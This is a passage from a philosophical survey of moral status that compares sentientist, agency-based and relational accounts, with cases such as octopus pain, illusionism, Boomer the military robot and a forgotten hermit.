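Those who would protect the planner also disagree about what we owe it. Mogensen compares someone who asks for money to buy food with someone who asks for money to give to her church. The first has a claim on our help that the second lacks, even if the second cares more about her faith than about eating, because our duties to help depend especially on people's welfare. Suppose the planner asks for better sensors so that its work will succeed. If Delon is right, success would be good for the planner, which gives us some reason to buy the sensors. If the planner is autonomous but has no welfare, we should let it pursue its plans, but we have no duty of beneficence to buy them.

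## Does the answer depend on what consciousness turns out to be?

Sentientists say that we can wrong a being if and only if it is capable of experience, but nobody has yet established what experience is. Materialists think the mind is wholly physical. Illusionists think that consciousness as philosophers usually describe it, with felt qualities that no physical account could capture, only seems to exist.

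Some accounts of consciousness can make its moral importance look puzzling. Global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory, holds that a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many other systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech. If that is all consciousness is, why would injuring an animal be seriously wrong if its brain broadcasts information in this way, but not wrong at all if it doesn't?

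Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, doubts that there is a good answer. He compares the role of consciousness in ethics to that of God's will, which many people agreed they had to obey while disagreeing about what it was and who could know it. Asking which animals are conscious doesn't explain why it should matter so much whether an animal is conscious, even though it seems to turn a hard moral question into a factual one.

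### Can we feel that pain is bad?

Most people would say that they know why it matters from their own case. Someone with a bad toothache doesn't need a moral theory to tell her that it is bad. She only has to attend to it, and it seems bad because of how it feels. Kammerer accepts that this impression is very strong, but he thinks materialists shouldn't trust it. Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, sets out the argument, which in paraphrase runs:

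1. Introspection presents consciousness as directly known and impossible to reduce to anything physical.
2. If materialism or illusionism is true, introspection is badly wrong about this, so it can't justify our other beliefs about consciousness.
3. The belief that consciousness has special moral importance rests mainly on introspection.
4. So if materialism or illusionism is true, that belief loses its main support.

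The belief could still be true, and Kammerer allows that there may be other reasons for it. But he thinks those reasons would leave it no more secure than moral convictions that people later gave up, such as the ancient Greeks' acceptance of slavery.

Dung replies that introspection gets some things right. Materialists accept that people usually know when they are in pain or seeing a red tomato, and people know these things by introspection. In his view, introspection's mistakes all concern whether consciousness is physical. Neither the judgement that I am in pain nor the judgement that my pain is bad implies anything about that. Following Luke Muehlhauser, he suggests that the second judgement amounts to "whatever this is, it is really bad", which could be true of a physical process.

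Dung denies that pain seems bad to us only because it seems to be more than a physical process. He is probably right, since a toothache seems just as bad to a convinced materialist as to anyone else. But if the judgement that pain is bad is neutral about what pain is, it also shows less. Someone with a toothache wants it to stop, can't concentrate and dreads the dentist. If she judges only that *this* is bad, whatever it is, she hasn't established that the experience is the bad part rather than, say, her frustrated wish for it to end. So introspection may justify the belief that pain is bad without showing whether a similar state would matter in a being that felt nothing.

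Dung also appeals to the fact that we worry much more about a patient who feels an operation than about the reflexes of a patient under anaesthetic. But a general anaesthetic removes a lot besides experience, including the patient's ability to notice or object to what is happening. Dung claims only that consciousness sometimes matters morally, and leaves open whether other properties matter too. His reply therefore defends consciousness as one source of moral status, but sentientists need it to be the only one.

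### Can illusionists believe in suffering?

Illusionism might seem to refute sentientism, because a property that nobody has can't give anyone moral status. Shepherd (2023), in *Non-human moral status*, argues that if illusionism is true, either none of us has moral status or our status depends on something else, and he sets aside the first option. An illusionist could then explain why so many philosophers connect moral status with consciousness by saying that when we introspect, we find things that matter, such as pains and the pursuit of personal projects, but can't separate them from the illusory qualities that seem to come with them.

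Veit and Browning, in *Defending Sentientism*, reply that this misrepresents illusionists, who deny that consciousness is what philosophers have taken it to be but don't deny that consciousness and suffering exist. Veit and Browning are themselves sentientists who hold a view close to illusionism. Frankish (2024), in *The ethical implications of illusionism*, likewise argues that consciousness can ground ethical value even if illusionism is true.

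This is a fair correction, but it changes what sentientism means. An illusionist has to identify suffering by something other than felt qualities as traditionally conceived, most naturally by what it does, such as making a creature desperate to escape. On that account, a robot whose states did all the same things would suffer too. The illusionist can still say that only suffering and enjoyment matter, but she can't deny that the robot's suffering is real on the grounds that it lacks some further felt quality.

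### An octopus with no fact of the matter

*Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) raises a separate problem for "type-B" materialism, a common form of materialism. Type-B materialists hold that consciousness is a physical process, but they agree that we can conceive of zombies, because nothing in our idea of consciousness ties it to anything physical.

Birch starts from a principle he expects to be widely acceptable. If a being's interests register in its conscious experience, they deserve more weight than those of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. He thinks the open question for many animals is whether any of their interests register in this way. He cites a study by Robyn Crook, who injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. They groomed the injured spot until she gave them a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid chambers where they had been injured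 and to prefer ones where they had received the anaesthetic. Their brains evidently represent the injury as bad, but this doesn't show that they feel it.

Scientific discoveries might not settle whether an octopus is conscious. Suppose scientists discover that two things are true of a human brain whenever its owner is conscious. The brain is doing a certain job, such as broadcasting information (property F), and a particular mechanism in the neocortex is doing that job (property N). An octopus has no neocortex, so it can have F but not N. The octopus may well be conscious if "consciousness" refers to F, but it isn't if the word refers to N.

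Birch looks for something that could settle which property the word refers to:

- **Our beliefs about the thing** usually help to fix what a word refers to. But type-B materialists think that many of our beliefs about consciousness are false, and that the rest are too thin to choose between F and N.
- **Experts** can tell us what "arthritis" refers to. Experts on consciousness refer us back to our own experiences, which always involve both properties.
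- **Successful predictions** might help, as Nicholas Shea suggests. For example, we can predict that people will remember what they consciously see better than what they see unconsciously. But F explains this in terms of cognition and N explains it equally well in terms of neurons.

The central idea comes from David Papineau, a type-B materialist. He holds that nothing makes our concept of consciousness refer to F rather than N, so further research couldn't remove the indeterminacy. Birch adds the moral principle and concludes that, if type-B materialism is true, it is indeterminate whether the interests of many birds, fish, insects and octopuses deserve the extra weight.

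We would still have to decide how to treat them. Birch considers four rules and finds a serious problem with each:

| Rule for animals whose consciousness is indeterminate | Problem |
|---|---|
| Treat them as conscious or as non-conscious, but be consistent | One arbitrary choice would govern our treatment of a vast number of animals |
| Treat them exactly as if they were conscious wherever they might suffer | It ignores determinacy, even when we can save only one of two animals from torture and only one is determinately conscious |
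| Treat them as conscious, but always put determinately conscious animals first | It favours animals because their neurons resemble ours |
| Treat them as conscious, but give extra weight to determinately conscious animals | It has the same bias, and we would have to choose the weight |

He argues against favouring our own kind of neurons by imagining a species of bird that evolves intelligence like ours and forms its own concept of consciousness. By the same reasoning, these birds could give extra weight to animals with bird brains and less to humans. We would surely think they were missing something important about us.

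Dung answers that sentientists can adopt a different form of materialism, "type-A", on which our idea of consciousness is already the idea of something functional or physical. Beliefs about what conscious beings can do, such as report what they see, could then help to fix what "consciousness" refers to, much as "transparent, odourless liquid" helps to pick out water. He argues that we can't accept type-B materialism while also holding that consciousness matters morally and that moral status is mostly determinate. Of these three views, he thinks we should give up type-B materialism, because it is the most contentious.

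Birch warns that rejecting a theory of mind because it leaves ethics in a bleak position would be wishful thinking. Dung could reply that he is weighing well-supported beliefs against a disputed one, but our conviction that there must be a fact about what we owe an octopus seems to be poor evidence about how a word for our own experiences gets its meaning. Type-A materialism also creates problems for sentientists. On that view we can't coherently conceive of zombies, so its defenders can't use Chalmers's trolley cases to show that consciousness matters. Birch also notes that "consciousness" might turn out to be ambiguous on a type-A view, with one meaning for the functional role and another for the brain state that fills that role in humans. Ethicists would then have to choose between the meanings.

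### Sentience in degrees

Ordinary vagueness is less alarming. The neocortex evolved gradually, so some extinct animals probably had something that was neither clearly a neocortex nor clearly not one. Birch expects few living species to be such borderline cases. Dung adds that ethics is full of vagueness. Perhaps you have a duty to give $10 a month to charity and no duty to give a million, but no single cent marks where the duty ends. Other proposed grounds of moral status, such as rationality, also have borderline cases.

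In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that sentience probably comes in degrees, and that it extends to more animals than people have often supposed. Bumblebees are less likely to avoid a painfully hot feeder when its food is much sweeter than a cool feeder's, which suggests they weigh the heat against the reward. After an electric shock, snails and fly larvae become more sensitive in general, as though in an anxious mood, although some of these animals have only tens of thousands of neurons.

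If sentience comes in degrees, the boundary of moral concern can still be sharp as long as sentience has a definite first step. Every being is then either sentient or not, even though some animals past that step have more sentience than others. Without a first step, there is no sharp division in sentience for the boundary to follow. Godfrey-Smith credits Selim Berker with pointing out that being *worthy* of consideration also comes in degrees. We can then say that the more clearly sentient a being is, the more worthy of consideration its interests are.

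This has the advantage of not ranking ordinary humans against one another, since we are all clearly sentient. But it doesn't tell us how much to discount a snail's interests. Being a borderline case of feeling pain is different from feeling a tenth as much pain as we do, so we can't simply multiply the snail's interests by a fraction.

Degrees don't solve Birch's problem either, because an octopus with F but not N isn't partway along a scale. Another of Godfrey-Smith's suggestions may be more useful here. He expects scientists to eventually replace the idea of felt experience with several more precise ones, and he thinks a different kind of moral concern could then attach to each. He can say this because he believes we decide how far moral concern extends, even though we discover which beings are sentient. For the octopus, we would then ask which of F and N we have reason to care about, instead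 of which is really consciousness. The case of the intelligent birds suggests that it is F. But F is a functional property, so anyone who accepts this answer is basing moral status on function, whereas sentientists base it on experience.

Godfrey-Smith still requires sentience for moral status. He describes an evening primrose that makes its nectar sweeter within three minutes of "hearing" a bee. He thinks the plant is seeking its own good, but that agency doesn't matter morally in a being that isn't sentient. In humans, he thinks agency matters a great deal, and in ways that don't reduce to how our lives feel. He admits that this view is somewhat unsystematic, and he presents it as one reasonable way to decide the question, not the only one.

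### Levy on what experience adds

In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) argues, without assuming illusionism, that functional properties matter morally. He relies on Ned Block's distinction between experience and "access consciousness". Information is access conscious if a being can use it in reasoning, speaking and acting, whether or not the being feels anything. According to Levy, philosophers often appeal to experience to explain why something matters morally when access consciousness could explain it equally well.

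Uriah Kriegel, for example, holds that we have dignity because nobody else can have our experiences. Levy rightly answers that his own thoughts about giraffes are just as private, whether or not they feel like anything. Bradford imagines a prisoner who wants his children to flourish and would be much better off if he were aware that they do. Levy is also right that the prisoner lacks information, so the example compares knowing with not knowing and provides no evidence about experience.

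Charles Siewert claims that people make a remark their own, and so become answerable for it, only if they experience endorsing it. Levy replies with the case of Donald, whose experience comes and goes without affecting how he thinks. If Donald says something racist and stands by it, we can hold him responsible without finding out whether he was having experiences at that moment. Levy seems right about responsibility, but the case doesn't show that a being can have moral status without sentience. Donald has experiences at other times, so sentientists can agree that he has moral status throughout.

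Kriegel also imagines God offering him a life of brilliant achievement on the condition that he never experience anything again. He thinks this would be no better for him than being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suspects that this reaction depends on culture, because the Greeks of Homer's time prized glory so highly that they might have accepted the offer for their own sakes. That is some reason for caution, but we don't conclude that being dead is good for a warrior just because he prefers a glorious death to a long life.

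Levy thinks mice pose a more serious problem. Kriegel and others claim that experience makes a being inviolable, so that we may not trade its welfare for anyone else's. Mice almost certainly have experiences, so on this view we apparently couldn't trap even a few of them to protect grain that many people depend on. Saying that richer experience brings higher status doesn't help, since we don't know that ours is the richest. Mantis shrimps have 12 to 16 kinds of colour-sensing cell, compared with our three. Levy adds that his own experience seems rather thin compared with what others report, and he wouldn't want that to lower his moral status. If cognitive abilities contribute to moral status in their own right, we can explain why humans matter more than mice or shrimps.

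That explanation has well-known problems with newborns. It also counts only against the view that experience alone determines *how much* a being matters. Someone who treats experience as a requirement for moral status can agree with Levy about the mice and still deny that a being without experience matters at all. Levy cautiously concludes that experience may be sufficient for moral value without being necessary, and that it may contribute relatively little.

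### Judging minds from the inside

Shepherd offers a reason to distrust the judgement that experience is necessary. When we ask whether a non-conscious mind contains anything of value, we tend to imagine our own mental life without consciousness. But we can introspect only the conscious parts of ourselves, so we couldn't have noticed in this way if something unconscious mattered. Peter Carruthers adds that people tend not to regard their unconscious desires as their own, so they could be wrong to think that frustrating those desires does them no harm.

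Veit and Browning reply that "pain" and "pleasure" refer to states that someone feels, and that scientists use other words, such as "nociception", for detecting damage without feeling it. Even simple machines evaluate things, and Veit and Browning also say that nobody has given a plausible reason why an unconscious evaluation should matter to the system that makes it.

This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who claims that non-conscious minds matter. Shepherd makes the weaker claim that we aren't sure enough that they *don't* matter to base policy on it, and a lack of arguments that they do doesn't make us sure.

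Shepherd leans towards protecting some creatures that have no experiences. Suppose we want to clear a field for a mediocre music festival, and a creature living there has no experiences and about 60,000 neurons, roughly as many as a snail. Shepherd expects that many people would let us exterminate it. Suppose instead that the creature still has no experiences but raises its young, forms relationships and carries out long-term plans. He thinks it arguably deserves protection because its life contains things that objective-list theories count as good.

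Veit and Browning object that such lists rest on intuition, which Shepherd tells us to distrust. They are right, but the same doubt applies to the intuition that the creature's life is worthless. Their better objection distinguishes welfare goods from welfare subjects, as Lee also does. With this distinction, a sentientist can accept the whole list.

They also suggest that sentientists can take account of cognitive sophistication, because it is evidence of how much an animal can feel. Levy's discussion of animals gives some reason to doubt this, since an animal that can't understand why it is in pain, or that the pain will soon end, may suffer more than we do.

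### If we knew what consciousness was

If scientists and philosophers established that consciousness is global broadcasting, we could investigate whether octopuses have it with no further puzzle about what the word refers to. A machine organised like the river planner might then turn out to be conscious too, in which case consciousness sentientists would join defenders of agency in protecting it. If consciousness instead turned out to be non-physical, Kammerer's reason for distrusting introspection would disappear. Birch suggests that the doubt about what our concept refers to would also disappear. But it might be even harder to find out which animals were conscious.

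Neither discovery would settle whether Vulcans have moral status, since everyone in that dispute already agrees about what they experience. We would still disagree about whether agency can matter in a being that lacks consciousness, and about how to weigh a mouse's pain against a human's. Illusionism would change the dispute over zombies more than the other theories would, because if it is true, we don't have the felt qualities that zombies are supposed to lack. But illusionists would still have to decide whether moral status depends on the states we call feelings, or whether having goals and plans is enough.

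## Is moral status a property of the being at all?

Sentientists and defenders of agency disagree about which properties give a being moral status, but both ask whether the being itself can suffer or plan, and then infer how we should treat it. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) reverse this order. They argue that our relations with other beings come first, and that we then credit those beings with properties that justify how we already treat them.

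### What the properties approach assumes

Coeckelbergh uses the term "properties approach" for inferring a being's moral status from its properties. The properties have to be non-moral, like the capacity for pain, so that we can find out whether a being has them before deciding how to treat it.

The approach implies that beings with the same relevant properties have the same status. Let Q(x) be all of x's morally relevant properties and, as before, let M(x) mean "x has moral status". For any two beings x and y, if Q(x) = Q(y), then M(x) ↔ M(y).

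Barrow's *Thinking unwise* discusses a case that tests this principle. A group of soldiers grew so attached to a military robot called Boomer that they gave it two medals and a funeral. They would not have done this for other robots of the same model. A relationist can say that Boomer had a moral status the others lacked. On the properties approach, either all of these robots had moral status or none did, unless Boomer differed in some relevant way.

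The properties approach claims both that moral status depends on a being's properties and that we should find out who has it by checking for those properties. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. We don't establish that children are sentient before comforting a crying child, but her distress may still give us a reason to comfort her. Sparrow also denies that we recognise persons by checking criteria, though his reasons concern the meaning of concepts such as remorse.

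### Which property, and who has it?

Gunkel objects that philosophers can't agree on the right property. Sentience, consciousness and autonomy all have defenders, and two philosophers who choose the same word may mean different things by it. Barrow gives autonomy as an example. On one definition, a machine is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. On another, it must also perceive its surroundings and learn from experience. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, adds that we have no "Book of Values" where we can look up the answer.

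Disagreement about which property grounds moral status is a reason for modesty, but it doesn't show that every answer is wrong. Philosophers disagree about the relational approach too, so if disagreement were enough to discredit a theory of moral status, it would also discredit the relational approach.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also appeal to the problem of other minds. We can't observe anyone else's pain directly, so we can't be certain that another being has the property we have chosen. Scientists and philosophers have practical ways to handle this uncertainty, but it might still seem to count against the properties approach itself.

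Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, replies that asking what we have good reason to believe is different from asking what is true. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, compares the question to whether there is life on distant planets. Astrobiologists argue over what would establish that there is, but their disagreement doesn't make the answer a matter of social agreement. Mosakas (2024), in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, therefore treats our uncertainty about minds as a practical limitation of a plausible account.

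Looking at relations instead doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what a being feels. If we don't know whether fish feel pain, learning that most people relate to fish as food won't help us find out. The relational approach avoids this problem only if the moral status of fish doesn't depend on whether they feel pain, and the difficulty of detecting pain is a poor reason to think it doesn't.

### Who chose the criteria?

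Gunkel objects that humans show bias when they take the criteria for moral status from their own capacities and then act as "judge and jury" over everyone else. He and Coeckelbergh add that powerful groups have used traits such as rationality to justify abusing those they ranked below themselves.

They are right about this history, but people have also reasoned from properties to include others. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that people in Western culture did so when they emancipated slaves and women and gave some animals moral status. Those who excluded others often made false claims about what those others could think or feel, and someone who reasons from properties can point this out.

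The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics gives a more direct answer in *Dispelling common misconceptions about sentience-centered ethics* (2025). It says that sentientists value humans because humans are sentient, and that critics have this backwards when they say sentientists value other sentient beings for resembling humans. If humans felt nothing, the sentientist criterion would exclude them and still include any being that did feel. It already excludes sponges, although sponges are animals, and it would include a sentient robot.

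A critic could say that we would never have thought of sentience as a criterion if we weren't sentient ourselves. That is probably true, but we can't judge whether an idea is correct from its origin. The reply relies on the claim that only sentient beings can be harmed or benefited, which defenders of plants and non-conscious agents reject. So it shows that sentientists aren't favouring humans, but not that their view is correct.

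The charge is harder to dismiss when the list contains only intellectual abilities. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) defends the properties approach by appealing to rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness, and recommends criteria that don't depend on species. A Martian or a machine could meet these criteria. But humans tend to surpass other animals in these abilities, so anyone who proposes them needs a reason for choosing them other than that we are good at them.

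Barrow argues that the charge of bias also applies to Gunkel's relational approach, because a human still judges whether a relationship with an animal or a robot counts, and usually decides whether to have the relationship at all. Müller likewise thinks it less speciesist to apply a criterion than to make a robot's status depend on how humans decide to respond to it. A relationist might answer that any theory humans devise will reflect a human point of view, but then this is not a fault specific to the properties approach.

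### Why start from relations?

Coeckelbergh's early paper also describes a gap between what people believe about robots and how they behave towards them. People who own Pleo, a toy dinosaur, or Paro, a care robot that looks like a baby seal, usually know that it is a machine, but they still stroke it, talk to it as they would to a pet and take care that it doesn't fall. Coeckelbergh thinks that anyone who takes the properties approach can only dismiss this behaviour as childish or ignorant.

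But someone who cries at a film knows that the characters are fictional. Müller mentions a 1940s study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving. Nearly everyone described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. We can explain this tendency, and even find it endearing, without concluding that the shapes matter for their own sake.

Coeckelbergh begins his alternative by suggesting that we can't understand a being apart from its relations. An animal has a place in an ecosystem and a history with other animals and with us, and he thinks that defining its moral standing in isolation from these is itself a moral violation. But he sees that a philosopher could infer a being's status from its relations, just as others infer it from properties. The same doubts would then apply, because we could be mistaken about the relations or their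 moral importance.

In the second step, Coeckelbergh turns to the relation between the person who ascribes moral status and the being that receives it. He argues that we always see a being from within a language and a culture at some point in history. He rejects the idea that a robot has a single correct status hidden behind its appearances, and writes, "What matters, morally speaking, is how the entity appears". He still thinks some ways of seeing a being are better than others, but he holds that we have to judge which are better in particular situations and that no theory of properties can settle it in advance.

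Both philosophers also draw on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when we encounter another person's "face", which makes a demand on us before we know what that person is like. Levinas meant human faces, but Gunkel and Coeckelbergh extend the idea to animals and possibly to machines. Coeckelbergh says it is disputed whether robots can appear to us as others, and he doesn't claim that they should count as others.

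They put the reversal more strongly in their 2025 chapter, saying that moral status depends on a being's relation to us and how we decide to respond to it. For example, a family might take in a stray dog, name it and let it sleep on the sofa, and only later explain that it matters because it is so intelligent and affectionate. Coeckelbergh adds that language partly creates moral status, through what he calls moral status declarations. These would work like the words of a registrar, which make a couple married instead of reporting that they already were.

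Gunkel and Coeckelbergh see several advantages in this approach. It can include rivers and forests, which have no minds, and it allows moral status to change as societies do. It also directs attention to how we treat others. For example, industrial farming defines animals as raw materials, which makes it easier to see a pig as a "what" than as a "who".

Their account of how people think is partly right, since we often find reasons for attachments we already have. But sometimes we learn about the property before we form any attachment. Someone who has never met an octopus may read about Crook's experiments and decide that we ought to treat octopuses better. Her relation to octopuses has changed only in that she has learned something about them.

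Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also say that the properties approach derives an "ought" from an "is", and that they do the reverse. This misdescribes the properties approach, which combines facts about which beings can suffer with the moral premise that whatever can suffer has moral status. The reverse inference is also hard to accept, because how we ought to treat a fish doesn't determine whether it feels pain.

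### Pencils and red-haired women

The most common objection is that the relational approach makes moral status depend on who happens to care. Müller restates it as a short argument:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

Müller likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care. If we replace "robots" with "pencils", the second premise is still true and the argument is still valid, but the conclusion is close to absurd. Requiring that I *want* to feel responsible after reflection doesn't help, since a reflective person can love her pencils. Replacing "I" with a whole society of pencil-worshippers doesn't help either. They could ask visitors to respect their customs, but not to believe that pencils have moral status.

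Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that the objection relies on too narrow an idea of relativism. They cite Robert Scott, who thought that people in a society without fixed standards have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They also cite Charles Ess, who distinguishes relativism from pluralism, the view that cultures share norms but interpret them differently. Coeckelbergh adds that a status people have established together becomes a social fact that no individual can change at will, and that the community's language limits what anyone can sensibly say about it.

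This deals with one man and his pencils, but not with a society that agrees to exclude some of its own members. Müller points out that we wouldn't conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thought so. Coeckelbergh wants to be able to criticise such a society, and says his approach allows it. But it is hard to say what the society has got wrong without mentioning facts about the women, such as that they suffer or have plans that others are thwarting. Ess's pluralism doesn't help either, because a sentientist can also say that all cultures should care about suffering but may differ over how to relieve it.

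Barrow argues that relational views also fail to guide action. His example is Jibo, a family robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a family member. If a stranger to the family mistreats Jibo, the family can complain that he has hurt *them*, but Barrow doubts that a relationist can say he had any reason to treat Jibo well for its own sake. McMahan's example of a Martian who finds an abandoned baby raises the same problem for views based on membership of the human community.

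Barrow's contrast slightly overstates how much guidance the properties approach gives. Philosophers disagree about which property matters and don't know whether ants have it, so they can't give a clear answer to someone who wants to know whether she may poison ants. But if two people disagree about whether Jibo feels pain, at least one of them is wrong, and further evidence could help them. If Jibo's status depends on each person's relationship with it, two people who disagree about its status could both be right, and they would have nothing to investigate.

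### Torrance's robot gardener

Torrance imagines a robot gardener whose owner mistreats it whenever its weeding isn't good enough. The robot reacts with convincing signs of distress. We can ask whether it is really distressed, and whether it is all right to treat it like that. A *realist*, in Torrance's sense, thinks both questions have correct answers, even if we never discover them. A *social relationist* thinks the answers depend on the attitudes society comes to adopt.

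Torrance is a realist partly because he thinks societies can be wrong in either direction about who can suffer. People who wrongly believe that millions of robots can suffer may spend resources on imaginary needs while real people go without, and people who wrongly deny it may allow suffering on an enormous scale. He notes that oppressors have often excused brutality by falsely denying that their victims could suffer. A social relationist can say that people later saw the victims differently, but has difficulty saying that the earlier view was *false*.

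Torrance also asks us to imagine the positions reversed. At a convention for the 500th anniversary of Turing's birth, artificial agents are debating whether humans can be happy or miserable. Some say there is no fact of the matter and that the answer depends on what artificial society decides. Torrance expects a human listening to the debate would find this very hard to accept.

The example is effective because our own pain seems especially unlikely to depend on what others agree on. But it supports realism about experience more than realism about moral status. Torrance acknowledges that someone could be a realist about pain and not about ethics. A thoroughgoing relativist about ethics could tell the artificial agents they are wrong about whether we suffer and still hold that whether our suffering matters depends on their moral outlook.

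Torrance agrees with defenders of the relational view that we learn to understand our own experiences partly through living with other people, and that machines will change what we mean by "society" and even by "we". He also thinks that their view deals better than his own with people's tendency to humanise machines. But he insists that our experiences also shape our social lives, which get much of their point from our capacity to be happy or miserable.

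### Do the properties come back?

Other critics say that the relational approach still relies on properties. In a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, Henrik Skaug Sætra calls it "a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach", because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. Sven Nyholm grants that we don't usually identify someone's non-moral properties first and then work out how to treat them, but he thinks that mental properties are still important in determining which treatment is *appropriate*.

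Nyholm's objection is the better one. People cuddle Paro because it is soft and looks like a baby seal, so its properties help cause the relationship. But nobody thinks that softness gives a being moral status, so a relationist can accept Sætra's causal point without giving up relationism. Nyholm's claim is harder for a relationist to accept because it concerns what justifies our treatment of others.

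Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never wanted to abolish properties. In their view, properties still count, but only as they appear to us within our social relations. They borrow Kant's idea that we can never know a thing as it is in itself. They also suggest that the properties approach may be a form of relationalism without recognizing it, because it mistakes the results of our relationships for their causes.

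Even if we know things only through appearances, some appearances correct others. In poor light, someone may mistake a doll for a sleeping baby and worry that it is cold. When she picks it up, she finds that it is made of cloth and stops worrying. She has learned something about the doll that makes her worry inappropriate, even if she still doesn't know the doll "in itself". A sentientist needs only this ordinary difference between how things first seem and what we find when we look more closely.

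### A forgotten man and a much-loved doll

Suppose a man has outlived everyone who knew him and lives in a remote hut. No official record mentions him, and nobody ever thinks about him. In a village far away, three generations of children have loved the same rag doll. A mine manager is about to release poison into the stream the man drinks from, and a visitor to the village is about to burn the doll.

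If moral status depends on whether somebody cares, a doll that somebody cares about has it, and a man nobody cares about does not. Mosakas raises social isolation as a problem for the relational approach. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* objects that the approach makes status depend on human recognition and leaves out AI systems that aren't social.

Relationists have several possible replies:

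- **Anyone who met the man would feel the demand that his face makes.** That may be so, but the manager will never meet him.
- **Our society treats all humans as having moral status, so the man is covered.** This protects him where he lives, but wouldn't protect him in a society whose customs excluded hermits.
- **Neglect is also a relation, and a bad one.** This is the most promising reply, and it fits the concern with animals whom we have stopped seeing as individuals. But people also neglect most stones. To explain why the man deserved better, we seem to need some fact about him, such as that the poison will hurt him or end a life that he wants to continue.

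Sentientists can explain both cases without saying that we may burn the doll. Harman (2007) argues in *Sacred Mountains and Beloved Fetuses* that loving or worshipping a thing cannot give it moral status, but that mistreating it is sometimes bad for those who love it. DeGrazia and Millum take a similar view of sacred objects in *Moral Status*. They doubt that such objects matter in their own right, partly because cultures differ so much in what they hold sacred, but think we can have reasons to respect these objects for the sake of the people who hold them sacred.

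Müller calls this "derived moral status". It would be wrong to step on his teddy bear, because he has moral status and the bear matters to him. He thinks that even stepping on one's own teddy bear can show a lack of self-respect, and that we may reasonably judge people by how they treat objects.

We can check whether a being's status is derived by imagining that everyone forgets about it. If the villagers forgot the doll, and nobody else cared about it, burning it would no longer seem to wrong anyone. Everybody has already forgotten the man, yet poisoning him would still be a terrible wrong.

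Mosakas proposes a hybrid view. He holds that consciousness is necessary for moral status, and that sentience and sapience (roughly, higher intellectual abilities) are each sufficient. But he thinks some things without moral status can have intrinsic moral worth because of their relations to us, such as being important symbols. The table compares his view with four others.

| View | Forgotten man | Loved doll |
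|---|---|---|
| Sentientism | Status | None, but burning it can wrong the villagers |
| Intellectual abilities only | Status | None, with the same qualification |
| Status comes from individuals who care | None | Status |
| Status is a social fact | Status if his society includes all humans | Status if the villagers have established it |
| Mosakas's hybrid | Status | None, but possibly some worth as a symbol |

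The doll's worth on the hybrid view is difficult to distinguish from Müller's derived status. To tell them apart, we would need a case in which destroying a symbol is wrong although nobody who values it loses anything. A possible case is one in which the last survivor of the village burns the doll after everyone else has died. Some people will feel that this is wrong. But the dead villagers may have wanted somebody to keep the doll, and Feinberg's example of the libel suggests that events can go against a person's interests without her ever knowing. If that explains the feeling, we don't need to assume that the doll itself has worth.

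Relationships can also affect what we owe to beings that already have moral status, such as our own children or, on Warren's view, our pets. A sentientist can accept much of this, as long as a neglected being still has some claims.

### Do we need the term "moral status"?

Two philosophers argue that we should stop talking about moral status rather than attribute it to relations. Sachs (2011), in *The Status of Moral Status*, considers three things the term could mean and argues that we can say each of them more clearly without it.

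On one reading, which fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, having moral status just consists in there being reasons, for the being's own sake, to treat it in certain ways. We could then state those reasons instead of saying that a dog has moral status. On another reading, moral status is a further fact about the being, beyond these reasons. But if someone asks why we shouldn't kick the dog, "because it would hurt her" seems a complete answer, and it is unclear what "and she has moral status" would add. On the third reading, which Sachs calls expressivist, people who use the term express an attitude instead of describing the being. They could express it more directly, for example by saying that they are against hurting dogs.

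Horta (2017) argues in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned* that the concept distorts our understanding of how to behave towards different individuals in different circumstances. Philosophers have typically used it to argue that adult humans rank above beings that lack certain abilities, and even those who reject the ranking have often accepted the concept. Such a ranking could mislead someone who has one dose of painkiller and must choose between a man with a mild headache and a pig with a broken leg. They may give the dose to the man because of his higher status, without asking how much pain each is in.

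If Sachs and Horta are right, most of the debate about sentience can be restated without the term "moral status". Saying that x has moral status is then shorthand for saying that there is a moral reason, for x's own sake, to do or refrain from doing something. Sentientists say that there is such a reason if and only if x is sentient. We can still ask whether there is a reason, for the Vulcan's sake, not to kill it, or a reason, for the river planner's sake, not to erase its memory. Relationists can still say that such reasons depend on our relations with the being.

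However, we still need the phrase "for its own sake", and much of the disagreement is about what that phrase requires. Van der Deijl says that a non-conscious robot has no "sake" for which we could act. Someone who thinks the planner does have one will disagree with him just as much after both stop using the term "moral status".

The debate about *full* and *partial* status would change more. We would have to ask separately whether there are reasons not to hurt a being, not to kill it, not to interfere with its choices, and to help it. Some of these reasons might be strong while others are weak or absent. Mogensen, for example, thinks that we might have to respect the choices of autonomous agents without feelings without having any duty to promote their good. Calling their status full or partial would not show which of these duties we have.

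## How can a property settle moral status if we cannot tell who has it?

Like relationists, some philosophers who accept that moral status depends on a being's properties are troubled that we can't observe another being's pain. They think sentience is the wrong property to look for. We have to decide now how to treat shrimps, insects and perhaps machines, but researchers disagree about which of them feel anything. Some think that only humans and perhaps other apes are conscious, and others think that everything is. These philosophers argue that if we can't find out who is sentient, we should judge moral status by a property we can identify.

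*Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status* (Dung, 2022) collects several versions of this argument, which Dung calls the epistemic objection. The biologist Marian Dawkins, for example, would assess animals' welfare by whether they are healthy and have what they want, because we can measure both without deciding whether the animals are conscious.

### Grounds and criteria

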